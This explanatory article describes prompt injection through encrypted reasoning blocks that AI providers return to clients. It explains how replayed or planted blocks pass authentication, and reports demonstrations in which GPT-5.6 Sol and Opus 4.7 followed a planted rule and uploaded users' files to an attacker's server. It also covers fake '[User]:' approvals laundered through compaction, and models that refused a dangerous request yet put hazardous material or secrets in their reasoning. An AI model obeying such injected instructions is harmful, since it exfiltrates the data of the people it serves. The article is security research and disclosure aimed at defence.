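# Invisible prompt injection through encrypted reasoning in multi-turn conversations with language models

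## Reasoning models, stateless APIs and prompt injection

Invisible prompt injection through encrypted reasoning is an attack on software that uses a large language model over the internet. Several companies, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini), hide the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They send it to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next message so that the model can continue from it. An attacker who inserts a valid encrypted block containing an instruction into someone else's conversation can steer the model's later output without anything unusual appearing in the readable text. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported the attack in August 2026 in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since tightened the rules for reusing such blocks.

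### Tokens, context and roles

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It computes which tokens are likely to come next in a sequence, adds one, and repeats until the output ends. The model's context is all the text it processes when producing its next output. The context has a maximum length, called the context window, and a conversation can influence the model only through what fits inside it.

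Developers reach the model through an application programming interface (API). Their program, the client, sends a request to the provider's server and gets a response. Each message in the request has one of several roles: system messages hold the developer's standing instructions, user messages hold what the person types, and assistant messages hold the model's earlier output. Models can also call tools, for instance to open a file, and the client runs the tool and sends back the result. Before the model runs, the server joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, with markers between the parts. Models are trained to give some roles more authority than others, but the roles are still labels within that sequence.

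Anthropic gives a small example in its developer documentation. The system message describes the model as a coding agent, and the user writes "Fix the failing test." The model has seen no code yet, so it asks which file the test is in. The user answers "tests/test_auth.py".

Reasoning, also known as chain of thought, is text that a model generates before its answer and then uses to produce that answer. Before asking about the file, a reasoning model might note that the request names no file, consider whether to guess or ask, and decide to ask. This reasoning consists of ordinary tokens, which enter the context in a part that the server marks as the model's own thinking (the reasoning channel). The model uses them in computing every word of the answer. On harder tasks, Claude restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail, according to Anthropic's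 *Thinking*, the current guide to the feature.

The hidden reasoning can easily be longer than the visible answer. In OpenAI's walkthrough *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, o4-mini used 148 tokens to respond to a request for a joke, and 128 of them were reasoning. For serious problems, OpenAI gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and the customer pays for all of them.

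### Why the client resends the conversation

Once the server has sent its response, the model retains nothing from the exchange. Answering a request does not change the model's parameters, and the next request may run on a different machine. If the client in the example sent only the user's second message, the model would receive a file path with no indication of what to do with it.

Most of these APIs therefore have a stateless mode, in which the server handles each request independently and the client sends the whole history every time. The second request in the example contains the system message, the instruction to fix the test, the model's question and the path, in that order. A chat program that appears to remember yesterday's conversation may just be storing this list and sending it again. The client therefore determines what the history contains. Because long conversations fill the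 context window, developers often shorten the history by dropping earlier turns or replacing them with a summary, which they call compaction.

OpenAI also offers a stored mode, in which its server keeps the earlier response and the client refers to it by an identifier. The stateless mode applies when the client turns storage off or the customer's organisation has an agreement that forbids OpenAI from retaining data.

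The client also has to send back the model's reasoning, at least when the model uses tools. Suppose the coding agent, now that it has the path, asks to open the file. It stops mid-task until a new request supplies the file's contents. Google's *Thought signatures*, a page of its cloud documentation, compares the returned reasoning to a "save state" from which the model resumes. Without it, the model would see that it had asked for the file, but not why. Gemini 3 models reject a request that leaves out the reasoning attached to a tool call in the current turn. It is less clear how much the reasoning helps. In a guide for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI reported a gain of about 3% on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair bugs in real software, but gave few details of the measurement.

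Older models lost their reasoning at the end of each turn, but newer ones keep it for the rest of the conversation. A turn runs from a user's message to the finished answer, including any tool calls. Google's *Thought Signatures*, the guide for direct users of the Gemini API, dates the change to a particular model. The other two companies made the change at different points in their own model series.

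| Provider | Field that holds the encrypted reasoning | Models that read reasoning from earlier turns by default |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `signature` | Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and their successors; all Fable and Mythos models |
| OpenAI | `encrypted_content` | The GPT-5.6 family |
| Google | `thoughtSignature` | Gemini 3.5 Flash and later |

The change matters for security because a malicious reasoning block stays in the context of a model that keeps old reasoning for as long as the client keeps sending it. If the model discards old reasoning, the block can affect only one turn.

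### Why providers hide the reasoning and then hand it over

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning in readable form (AWS, *Differences in thinking across model versions*, 2026), though Anthropic encrypted the passages that its safety systems flagged. With the Claude 4 models, the company switched to returning a summary and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning.

Companies encrypt reasoning partly for competitive reasons. A company can train its own model on the output of a better one, a practice known as distillation, and reasoning is the most useful output for this because it shows the steps as well as the result. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page on recent changes to its API, gives distillation as the reason for the encryption. It describes distillation campaigns run through thousands of fake accounts and warns that a model trained this way can acquire the original's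 capabilities without its safeguards. This is Anthropic's account of its own conduct, and both its safety argument and its commercial interest favor encryption.

The other motive is to protect sensitive content in the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues found a way to read encrypted blocks and used it on 315,320 that developers had published in public code repositories, mostly without knowing what was inside. They recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys. Some of the personal information had never appeared in the user's input. In some cases, the model refused a dangerous request in its visible answer but included the hazardous material in its reasoning. These findings support the concern about sensitive content, but they also show that encryption had not kept it secret.

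Encrypted reasoning leaves the provider's servers because storing it there costs money and some customers forbid it. Where storage is allowed, a provider can keep the reasoning and give the client a reference number, as OpenAI does in its stored mode. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it keeps neither their prompts nor the model's responses after processing a request. Storing the reasoning would break that promise. For these customers, the client stores the encrypted reasoning, which it cannot read, and sends it back with the next request. The server decrypts it in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it without writing it to disk.

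In the running example, the first response reaches the client in roughly this form, which leaves out the nesting and labels of the real format:

```
{
  "thinking":  "",
  "signature": "EqQBCkYIBxgCKkD...",
  "text":      "Which file is it in?"
}
```

The first field holds a readable summary of the reasoning, though on Anthropic's newer models it is empty by default. The second holds the full reasoning as an encrypted string, and the third holds the answer. The first two fields make up the reasoning block, which the client is supposed to send back unchanged.

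At Anthropic, a separate model writes the summary of the reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. When the client sends the block back, the server rebuilds the reasoning from the opaque string and ignores any text the client has typed into the empty summary field. Someone who checks a conversation by reading the summaries is therefore reading a paraphrase that has no effect on the model's later responses. The original reasoning can look quite different. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a blog post by Willison (2026) on the paper of the same name, reproduces a fragment from GPT-5.5 in which the model works on a web page's style sheet in clipped notes such as "Need maybe not need."

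### Authenticated encryption

Text that passes through the customer's hands needs protection from tampering as well as from reading. Some forms of encryption allow a person who cannot read a message to change it in predictable ways, which could let a customer insert words into the model's reasoning. The standard remedy is authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD), which hides a message and makes any change to it detectable.

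1. The provider holds a secret key, which never leaves its servers. The same key encrypts and decrypts.
2. For each new block the server chooses a nonce, a value that it uses only once with that key. The nonce need not be secret. It ensures that two encryptions of the same text look unrelated.
3. From the key, the nonce and the reasoning, the server computes the ciphertext, the scrambled version of the reasoning.
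4. The server also computes a tag, a short check value that depends on the key, the nonce, the ciphertext and the associated data. Associated data is information that the server leaves unencrypted but wants to protect against change, for example the name of the model that wrote the block.
5. When the block comes back, the server checks the tag against everything else it has received. If the tag fits, the server accepts the decrypted reasoning. If it does not fit, the server rejects the block and releases no text.

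In symbols, with K for the key, N for the nonce, A for the associated data, P for the reasoning, C for the ciphertext and T for the tag:

Encrypt(K, N, A, P) = (C, T)

Decrypt(K, N, A, C, T) = P, or an error

A failed check means that at least one of the inputs differs from what the server used when it made the block. It does not show which inputs differ, or whether an attacker or a faulty program caused the difference. The client cannot repair the damage, because computing a new tag requires the key, and a random guess at a 128-bit tag, a common length, has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being correct.

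Associated data can also include facts that the server knows without reading them from the block, such as the account behind the current request. The tag ties a block to an account only if the server includes the account number when it makes the block, in which case the block will fail under any other account.

Outside researchers have had to infer that the providers use a scheme of this kind. As Panfilov and colleagues note, no provider had described its cryptography in detail by July 2026. The cryptographer Matthew Green had also inferred such a scheme earlier that year from experiments, which he describes in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. The random-looking strings in OpenAI's and Anthropic's blocks grew and shrank with the amount of reasoning, and any change to them produced an error. Anthropic calls its field a signature, but Green found no sign of a digital signature in it.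 Anyone can verify a digital signature with a public key, but checking an AEAD tag requires the secret key, so a client can find out whether a block is genuine only by sending it to the provider.

A successful check shows only that somebody with the key made this ciphertext together with this associated data. It does not show that the block belongs in the current conversation, and Green found that unaltered blocks also passed in other sessions and other accounts. The check also does not evaluate the content of the reasoning.

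### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the use of text to make a language model depart from the instructions its developer or user gave it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something that makes the model reveal its system message or ignore its restrictions. In indirect prompt injection, a term introduced by Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) in *Not what you've signed up for*, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will later retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a code file. In the example conversation, a comment inside `tests/test_auth.py` could tell the coding agent to send the user's passwords to an outside address. The attack is possible because the comment and the user's request both reach the model as text in the same context, so the model has no sure way to tell the data it should work on from the instructions it should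 follow. Greshake and colleagues showed that the planted text can even be invisible to a person looking at the page, as long as the model receives it.

Developers can search a file or a web page for suspicious instructions, including ones that a browser does not display, but they cannot search an encrypted reasoning block. The client forwards the block without being able to read it, the server checks that it is intact, and the model receives the contents as its own earlier thinking. A valid block that contained someone else's instruction would pass the server's check.

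## What the server checks before it decrypts a reasoning block

When the client in the example sends its second request, it includes the reasoning block behind the model's question. The server has to decide whether to accept the block and whether to let the model read it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google document the beginning and end of this process, but the evidence for the middle comes mostly from error messages and outside experiments.

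1. The block arrives as a field in the request. All three companies document the field and tell developers to return it unchanged.
2. The server finds the key. No company explains how. Researchers infer that an unencrypted header guides the search. Depending on the provider, according to Panfilov and colleagues, the header can name the model, the type and version of the block, and the key.
3. The server verifies the tag. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a page for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, confirms that a check takes place. Its use of an AEAD tag is an inference.
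4. The server decrypts the reasoning. OpenAI documents this step for customers whose data it may not store, but does not name the cipher.
5. The server keeps the reasoning or drops it. OpenAI and Anthropic document their rules, which differ from model to model.
6. The server puts the reasoning it has kept into the reasoning channel, presumably at the point where the block stood in the conversation. The companies describe this only in outline.
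7. The model continues from the whole context, including the restored reasoning. The companies give this as the purpose of the design, and experiments confirm that it happens.

The order of the middle steps is uncertain. A server could save work by discarding blocks from old turns without decrypting them, or it could decrypt every block and then choose which to keep. The client would get the same answer either way.

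### Altered blocks and replayed blocks

Green tested the verification in May 2026 with blocks from Claude and GPT models. He reports in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that Anthropic's block contains several opaque fields. The server rejected the block if he altered one of these fields or replaced it with the same field from another genuine block. The tag must therefore cover the fields together, so an attacker can't assemble a new block from parts of old ones. Green could freely change everything outside those fields.

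The nonces in Anthropic's blocks are 12 bytes long, which led Green to suspect one of two common AEAD schemes, AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305. He thought this length was "probably a bit too short". If the server picks nonces at random, the chance that two of n blocks under one key share a nonce is about n²/2^97, or roughly 1 in 160,000 for a trillion blocks. An attacker would first have to find such a pair, but could then partly cancel out the encryption and might be able to forge tags. Green tried to read or alter the blocks directly and failed.

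His best guess was that OpenAI's blocks use Fernet, a public format for encrypted tokens. A block that a user quotes in *Codex App*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, begins with `gAAA`, as Fernet tokens do. Fernet has a tag but no associated data, so if he is right, OpenAI would have to put facts such as the customer's account inside the encrypted text or check them separately.

None of this protection prevented replay, in which someone sends an unaltered block somewhere other than where it came from. Green sent old blocks back out of order in the same session, then in new sessions, then in sessions under a different account. Both companies' servers accepted them without a visible error.

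He concluded that each provider probably used a single global key for everyone's reasoning. If each account had its own key, and the server chose the key based on who sent the request, a block from another account would fail to decrypt. His tests do not quite prove there was only one key, because a server could also keep separate keys and pick the right one from the block's header. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, since in both cases the server decrypts a block without requiring that it come from the sender's account. It matters more to customers who have paid for strict data handling, because if a single, rarely changed key leaked, it would expose the reasoning of all of them.

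One earlier piece of evidence is hard to reconcile with Green's result. In February, Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) reported an incident with LiteLLM, their software for distributing requests among AI services. Some customers spread their traffic over several OpenAI organisations, the units to which OpenAI's API accounts belong. When the second request of a conversation went to a different organisation from the first, OpenAI refused it with the message "Encrypted content organization_id did not match the target organization." The user in *Codex App* got the same message after hitting a usage limit and switching from a ChatGPT login to an API key.

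OpenAI therefore already had some check on who owned a block. A failed tag alone could not have identified the organisation as the problem, so the server must have compared the two organisations directly. Green does not say whether his accounts belonged to different organisations, and OpenAI told him that it could not reproduce his report. But by July, Panfilov and colleagues were decoding GPT blocks from strangers' public logs, and they could hardly have shared an organisation with all those strangers. Either the check covered only some accounts or some ways of reaching the API, or OpenAI had relaxed it by then.

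### Accepted blocks and blocks that the model reads

If the server returns no error, the block has probably passed verification. But the model may not have read it, because the server can accept a block and then leave its text out of the context. OpenAI used to do this routinely. *Responses API Context Management*, another thread on its forum, quotes the company's guidance that the model does not see reasoning from an older turn "even if developers send them in their API requests".

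Green calls a replayed block "semantically active" if the server accepts it and the model also reads it. In most of his replays, the output did not show whether the model had read the block. The clearest exception involved GPT-5.5, which reasoned about a social security number in one session. Green then placed the encrypted block from that session in a new session under another account, and the same number appeared in the output, although he had not asked the model for it. The replayed block is the only plausible source.

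The replays without a visible effect are harder to interpret. Green also had models reason about secrets, then replayed the blocks in new sessions where he encouraged the model to reveal the secrets. If he had told the model in the original session to keep the secret, it mostly did so in the new session too. The server might have dropped the reasoning, or the model might equally have read the secret and obeyed the instruction to keep it.

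Panfilov and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that models read replayed blocks. They attached a block from one model to a request to a weaker model from the same company, and got the weaker model to copy out the reasoning. They repeated this on 120 programming problems per model and compared the length of each copy with the number of reasoning tokens the company had billed. According to their summary of the work, the median ratio was 1.00 at all three companies, and between 82% and 89% of the copies came within 5% of the billed count. They could not confirm every word because they had no originals to compare with, but a model that had not received the reasoning could hardly match its length so closely on so many problems.

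### Replay across sessions, users and models

Panfilov and colleagues distinguish three kinds of compatibility, each of which gives an attacker more room:

- *Across sessions:* a customer can reorder blocks, or reuse them in another conversation. This is convenient for customers who cut or edit long histories, but it also allows someone to construct a conversation that never took place.
- *Across users:* one customer can use a block from another customer's session. A company that spreads its traffic over several accounts benefits from this, as LiteLLM's trouble shows. So does a stranger who finds the block in a public log.
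- *Across models:* one model can read a block that another produced. A customer can then switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task without losing the reasoning, and the provider can reroute requests when a model is busy.

Tests in early July 2026 examined which models could read each other's reasoning blocks. A combination counted as compatible only if the receiving model reacted to the replayed reasoning, so acceptance by the server alone was not enough.

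| Provider | Models whose blocks they replayed | Result in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Every model could read every other model's blocks, except those from Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o4-mini | The GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from all earlier generations |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, Robotics 1.6, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite | Every model could read every other model's blocks |

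Gemini Robotics 1.6 could also read blocks from the older Gemini 2.5 series, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did not react to them. The exception for Fable 5 suggests that Anthropic could already tell which model wrote a block and had chosen to restrict only its strongest model.

These results for Claude differ from what Green found in May. He could replay OpenAI's blocks across models, but "the Claudes got fussy about this". He does not list the Claude models he tried or describe what went wrong. Anthropic may have loosened its rules between May and July, or Green may have tried combinations or placements that did not work. The July experiments used named models and produced readable output, so they are better evidence of what was possible that month.

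The companies have since narrowed this compatibility. OpenAI now drops reasoning when a customer switches to another model family or to a less capable model in the same family, so a GPT-5.6 model should no longer read a block from GPT-5. The rule within a family is less clear, because OpenAI's guide lists Sol, Terra and Luna as GPT-5.6 models that can reuse each other's reasoning. Anthropic drops any block that the current model is not allowed to read and lets the request continue.

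### Current turns and past turns

The effect of a block also depends on where it is in the conversation. A past-turn block belongs to an assistant message the model has already finished. In the running example, it would come just before the question "Which file is it in?", with the user's reply after it. A current-turn block belongs to an assistant message that is still in progress, such as one where the model has requested to open `tests/test_auth.py` but has not yet received the contents.

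In the current-turn tests by Panfilov and colleagues, the model's visible answer continued directly from the inserted reasoning. Every GPT and Gemini model they tested accepted this insertion in July, as did the Claude 4.5 generation. With the Gemini models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the client could also write the first words of the visible answer, which gives an attacker more control over the rest of it. Past-turn insertion worked only with models that keep reasoning from earlier turns, including Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 series.

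If a server discards reasoning at the end of each turn, an attacker cannot inject a prompt through a reasoning block from a past turn. The server removes the block before it assembles the context, even if the block's tag is valid. This rule cannot protect the current turn, because a model waiting for a tool result still needs the reasoning that led it to call the tool. Anthropic advises developers to leave that reasoning intact until the tool call is complete, including with its newest models.

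The protection is also limited because a turn can be very long. Within one turn, a coding agent may open files, run tests and edit code dozens of times before it gives its final answer. *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hidden reasoning can stay in the context through all of these tool calls. The paper describes removing reasoning between turns as the providers' default, which is true of older models but no longer of many new ones.

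Developers run OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on their own machines, so they handle its reasoning as readable text and can see how the older rule works. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the model writes its reasoning to a channel called `analysis` and its answer to one called `final`. Once the model has given a final answer, the developer should drop the earlier analysis messages from later requests. If the model's last message was a tool call, the developer should keep the analysis written since the previous final answer. OpenAI's hosted models may use a different format, but their older default follows the same logic.

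For hosted models, OpenAI now lets the client choose which turns' reasoning the model reads, using the `reasoning.context` setting. With `current_turn`, the model reads only reasoning from the active turn. With `all_turns`, the default for the GPT-5.6 family, it also reads compatible reasoning from earlier turns if the client has sent it or OpenAI has stored it. GPT-6.1 Sol also supports `all_turns`, but OpenAI does not state its default. Each response includes the setting that the server applied.

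According to Anthropic's older documentation, developers could leave old blocks in the history because the API automatically ignored thinking from previous turns. On newer models that keep this thinking, developers can have the server clear it, starting with the oldest blocks.

A block left out of the context can remain in the history. Under `current_turn`, OpenAI lets clients keep sending old reasoning items, but the server does not show them to the model. The client can change this setting with each request, so a block withheld from the model in one request could reach it in a later one. The same could happen when a customer moves from a model that discards old reasoning to one that keeps it, if the new model is allowed to read the old one's blocks. Under the July rules, this would have been possible with a move from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 5.

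### Authentic text and trustworthy text

Anthropic's older documentation described the signature as a token that "verifies that the thinking block was generated by Claude". This is accurate, but a block that Claude generated can still contain an attacker's instruction. If the instruction is in Claude's input, Claude may repeat it while thinking about it, and the server then encrypts this reasoning and gives it a valid tag, as it would any other.

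In the AEAD notation used earlier, a successful check means that the provider's system once computed Encrypt(K, N, A, P) for this reasoning P. How far that guarantee extends depends on the associated data A:

- If A contains only the model's name and the version of the format, the check gives the same result in every conversation and for every customer.
- If A contains the account number, a block from another account fails.
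- If A also contains a fingerprint of the preceding conversation, which the server computes afresh from each request, the block fails when someone moves it or rewrites what came before it.

The replays of May and July are consistent with the first case. Panfilov and colleagues describe the flaw as authenticating a block's content but not its context. When Green reported his replays, Anthropic told him it saw no security implications. For some of their models, Anthropic and OpenAI have since added checks on the preceding conversation and the account. Anthropic now says it did so because reasoning produced under one set of instructions should not be replayed under another, possibly hostile, set.

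These checks can show that a block belongs where it is, but not that its text is safe to follow, because changing the associated data doesn't change the plaintext. Suppose the coding agent opens `tests/test_auth.py`, finds a malicious comment and restates it in its reasoning. The resulting block comes from the right model and account, at the right point in the right conversation, so it will pass every check when the client sends it back.

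## How an instruction gets into a valid block and reaches a victim

The server's check prevents an attacker from forging a reasoning block, but the attacker can get the model to generate one. Anyone with an API account can do this by sending the model an instruction and letting it reason. The attacker then has to get the resulting block into someone else's conversation.

### Making a planted block

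An attacker can skip this step on services that return the reasoning to the client in an editable field. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) gives DeepSeek V4 Flash as an example. The attacker can write reasoning and submit it as the model's earlier output, and the model will continue from it.

With encrypted reasoning, anything the attacker types will fail the check. Panfilov and colleagues got around this with nothing more than ordinary API access:

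1. The attacker sends the instruction to a model as a user message, for instance as a standing rule about how to handle a certain kind of file.
2. The model considers the rule in its reasoning and restates it there.
3. The server encrypts the reasoning, computes the tag and returns the block along with the visible answer.
4. The attacker saves the block and throws away the rest of the conversation.

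The attacker is the legitimate user of the session in these steps, so none of them is a prompt injection. A model that agrees to back up its user's files to an address the user has chosen is behaving as intended. The backup rule becomes malicious only in a conversation whose user never gave it and does not control the address. A provider that screens requests for abuse would therefore probably find little to object to when the model writes the block.

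The attacker cannot dictate the reasoning word for word. The model phrases the rule in its own words and may add doubts about it, which would end up in the same block. The attack needs reasoning in which the model has adopted the rule, or "internalized" it, as Panfilov and colleagues put it.

Users can steer a model's hidden reasoning to a considerable degree. In one test, the researchers asked GPT-5 to pick an obscure topic in chemistry, work through it privately and reveal nothing. The visible answer was only "Ready", but the decoded reasoning contained the topic and a worked example. Models also copy material into their reasoning without being asked. In the public logs that the researchers decoded, secrets often leaked after a user told an agent to clean up the session for sharing, because the model restated the passwords in its reasoning before removing them.

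An attacker could also test a block before using it. In July 2026 they could have a weaker model transcribe it, but it was simpler to replay the block in their own session and see whether the model obeyed. They could discard the failures and keep one block that worked. Since the servers did not tie blocks to a conversation at the time, the attacker could presumably have reused that block on any number of victims.

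### Four routes to a victim

The table lists the ways a planted block could reach a victim's conversation. Its last column separates the route researchers have tested from those they have only proposed or that follow from related results.

| Route | What the attacker must control | What the victim does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported trace | A trace that other people download or receive | Resumes the trace with their own account and tools | Demonstrated |
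| Client-submitted block | Their own input to an application that forwards reasoning blocks unchecked | Operates the application | Proposed |
| Intermediary insertion | A relay or a store of saved conversations | Continues a conversation as usual | Inferred |
| Self-written injection | A file, web page or other text that the model will read | Gives the model a task that leads it to the text | Inferred |

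Imported traces, client-submitted blocks and intermediary insertion usually work only if the server accepts a block outside the conversation it came from. Self-written injection does not need this, because the victim's own session produces the block.

### Imported traces and the two demonstrations

An agent working on a research problem can run for hours and cost a lot of money, so someone who wants to build on a published run may load its trace and continue from the end. An attacker could publish a trace with a planted block in it, or add the block to a copy of someone else's trace, and wait for people to resume it.

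Many suitable traces are available online. Panfilov and colleagues collected from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code, models and data, 6,708 agent sessions that still contained reasoning blocks. This count doesn't measure how often people resume a stranger's session, which may be rare. Resuming a session shared by a colleague or stored by a company would carry the same risk if an attacker had been able to alter it.

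The researchers tested the attack twice. Both times, one model wrote the planted thought and a stronger model from the same company acted on it. The loose compatibility rules of July 2026 allowed this.

In a deliberately minimal first test, the researchers gave o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, a rule that it should back up any PowerPoint file it worked with to a certain web address, supposedly to protect the data. They took the reasoning block from its response and put it in a new conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol, where they asked for a script to add a closing slide thanking the audience. Sol's script added the slide and also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server.

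The new request mentioned neither a backup nor the address, so the instruction must have come from the block. The rule and the request were both about PowerPoint files, so the request was "unrelated", as the researchers call it, only in that it belonged to a different conversation. The test therefore shows that a planted rule can take effect when its condition is met, but not that a planted thought can divert a model from an unrelated task. Sol also only wrote the script, and the presentation would have left the victim's computer only if someone had run the script without noticing the upload.

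The second test came closer to a real attack. It used traces from *PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark in which an AI agent has ten hours on one high-end GPU, an H100, to improve a basic language model's performance at a task such as competition mathematics. The agent was Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. The researchers had Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, think about an additional duty to keep notes on the research method in a text file and upload it to the attacker's server after each update. They placed the resulting block near the end of a trace and continued the run as a victim would. Opus 4.7 followed the instruction and uploaded the file after every change.

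In this case the agent carried out the upload itself, and a single block led to a series of actions. The notes could be valuable to a competitor because they would show what a research group was trying and in what order. The block's position near the end of the trace may have helped the attack, since little text separated it from the point where the run continued. The researchers report no test with the block earlier in the trace. An attacker who publishes a trace can choose the position, so a dependence on position would hardly limit the initial effect. However, it is unclear how long the effect would last once a resumed run had added hours of new text.

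### What the demonstrations leave out

The descriptions of both tests are brief and give no success rates or numbers of trials. Opus 4.7 may have obeyed every time, or only once in many trials. A single success proves that the attack was possible, but someone who resumes traces can learn very little from it about the size of the risk.

Neither test had a control in which the model received the same instruction in plain text, for example in an earlier user message or in a file that the agent opened. The tests therefore can't show how much the reasoning channel contributed, and the instruction alone may account for much of the effect. The researchers adapted the PowerPoint rule from *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that some of them had worked on. *Skill-Inject* put attack instructions into skill files, which are directions that an agent loads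 for a particular kind of task. The backup rule was one of 41 instructions that could be harmless or harmful depending on the circumstances.

With no further guidance about security, agents carried out such instructions in 41% of cases with Haiku 4.5, 79% with Gemini 3 Flash, and more than 50% with most of the other models. These figures cannot replace the missing control, because Schmotz and colleagues tested neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Opus 4.7, and an agent has more reason to follow a skill file than a stray sentence in a document. Still, agents quite often upload files because of a plausible rule in plain text, so one success with a hidden rule is weak evidence that hiding it made the model more obedient.

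The paper's account of the tests also omits the text of the planted thoughts, although the researchers had a method for decoding them. The text matters because a thought that only repeats the rule might work less well than one in which the model decides to follow it. A post that Panfilov and colleagues published with the security company Snyk includes a picture of the PowerPoint rule inside an encrypted block, but the picture is labeled a reconstruction in the caption. Its wording is nearly identical to the instruction that o4-mini received, and o4-mini's actual thought may have been different. The picture also shows a victim resuming a shared session, whereas in the test the researchers moved the block to a new conversation themselves.

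Before publishing, the researchers reported the attacks to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and to Microsoft and Hugging Face. The model providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers could then no longer launch the same attacks. They do not say which versions of the prompt injection they retried, or whether they looked for new ones.

### Blocks added by a user or an intermediary

Green had warned of a different route in May, in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. A company with a chat window on its website passes its visitors' messages on to the provider. It sends them in JSON, a text format for structured data, where a reasoning block is another item in the conversation. Green argued that if visitors can insert their own JSON, they can add reasoning blocks and make the model behave unpredictably. He did not test this on an application.

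Whether the attack would work depends on how the developer built the application. Pasting a block into the chat window normally achieves nothing, because the application stores the block as the text of a user message, where the provider's server would not decrypt it. But the developer could allow the attack by inserting the visitor's text into the JSON without first marking its quotation marks and brackets as ordinary characters, or by letting the visitor's browser keep the conversation and send back the whole list of messages each time. The second mistake is easy to make, since the provider's own API works in much the same way. Unlike the developer's company, though, the provider can verify the reasoning blocks it receives.

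The victim here is the company that runs the application. Suppose its model can issue refunds, and a visitor wants one that the rules do not allow. The visitor could type an instruction into the chat window. A planted block would put the same instruction into the reasoning channel, bypassing any filter the company applies to visitors' messages. The visitor could make the block with their own API account. If the application sends its reasoning blocks to the browser, the visitor could also get one by chatting with the application, and that block would come from the company's own account and model.

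Anthropic told Green it might add a warning for application developers to its documentation. He thought this was reasonable, except that it relies on the developers.

Intermediary insertion requires deeper access but doesn't depend on mishandled user input. Companies often send requests through a relay such as LiteLLM, and agent software saves conversations so people can return to them. An attacker who has taken over the relay or can write to the saved conversations can add a block to an assistant message or replace an existing block with a planted one. The victim only has to continue the conversation. The readable messages stay the same, so rereading them wouldn't reveal the tampering.

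Nobody appears to have tested this with reasoning blocks, but earlier findings suggest it could work. Green's replays showed that the servers accepted blocks from other sessions and accounts, and a server cannot tell whether the customer or an intruder put a block into a request. An intruder could also plausibly get the access needed to insert one. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can write to a saved session or a memory file that the agent's software later loads. In the paper's experiments, old records replayed through such files got past a filter modelled on one that OpenAI uses in Codex, its coding agent. Those records were readable text, so the experiments support the assumption about access but did not test encrypted blocks.

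An intruder with this much access could just as well rewrite the readable messages or copy them all. A planted block would mainly appeal to someone who wanted to influence a conversation for a long time without the victim noticing.

### Instructions that the model copies into its own reasoning

Self-written injection requires the least from the attacker, who needs no API account, no block and no access to the victim's history. A malicious comment in `tests/test_auth.py` is enough if the model restates it in its reasoning.

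The block will still contain the restated instruction even if the developer's software drops old tool results to save space, or the user notices the malicious comment and deletes it from the conversation. Something similar may have happened to secrets in the public logs. Panfilov and colleagues recovered 704 sensitive items from the reasoning in real users' sessions, and 64 of them appeared nowhere in the readable history. They suggest that some users had removed an item from the visible text but left the encrypted copy, although the model may also have supplied some of these items from memory.

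In models that discard old reasoning, the copy's effect should end with the turn, but an attacker may be able to prolong the turn. Discussing a different attack, Qu and colleagues point out that someone who injects instructions through a tool can trigger a series of tool calls before the turn ends.

No published experiment seems to have traced an instruction from a file, through encrypted reasoning, to a later action. The closest evidence comes from compaction, where text from an untrusted source can also return to the context in a more trusted form.

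*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) compares how nine coding agents prepare a conversation for summarising. Five of them join the messages into one string and mark each speaker with a label such as "[User]:". An attacker can put a line with the same label in a web page or file, stating that the user has already approved a certain command. In 87–100% of trials with these five agents, the summary presented the false approval as the user's own. The other four agents keep the speaker's role in a separate field, which text in a file cannot imitate, and the attack never succeeded against them.

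Dabirsiaghi also checked whether the agents acted on the false approval. In staged tests with a full context window, they ran the attacker's command about 20–40% of the time. In live sessions, an agent called pi ran it about 50% of the time, but never when the line was missing from an otherwise identical web page.

Even in the four agents that resisted the attack, the command often survived in the summary, attributed to a document. Whether the model treats a command as text from a document or as its own task should also matter for reasoning. If the model notes that the test file contains a suspicious order to send passwords somewhere and decides to ignore it, the block will carry the order with a warning. But if the model adds the order to its to-do list, the model itself will have produced the kind of block an attacker would plant.

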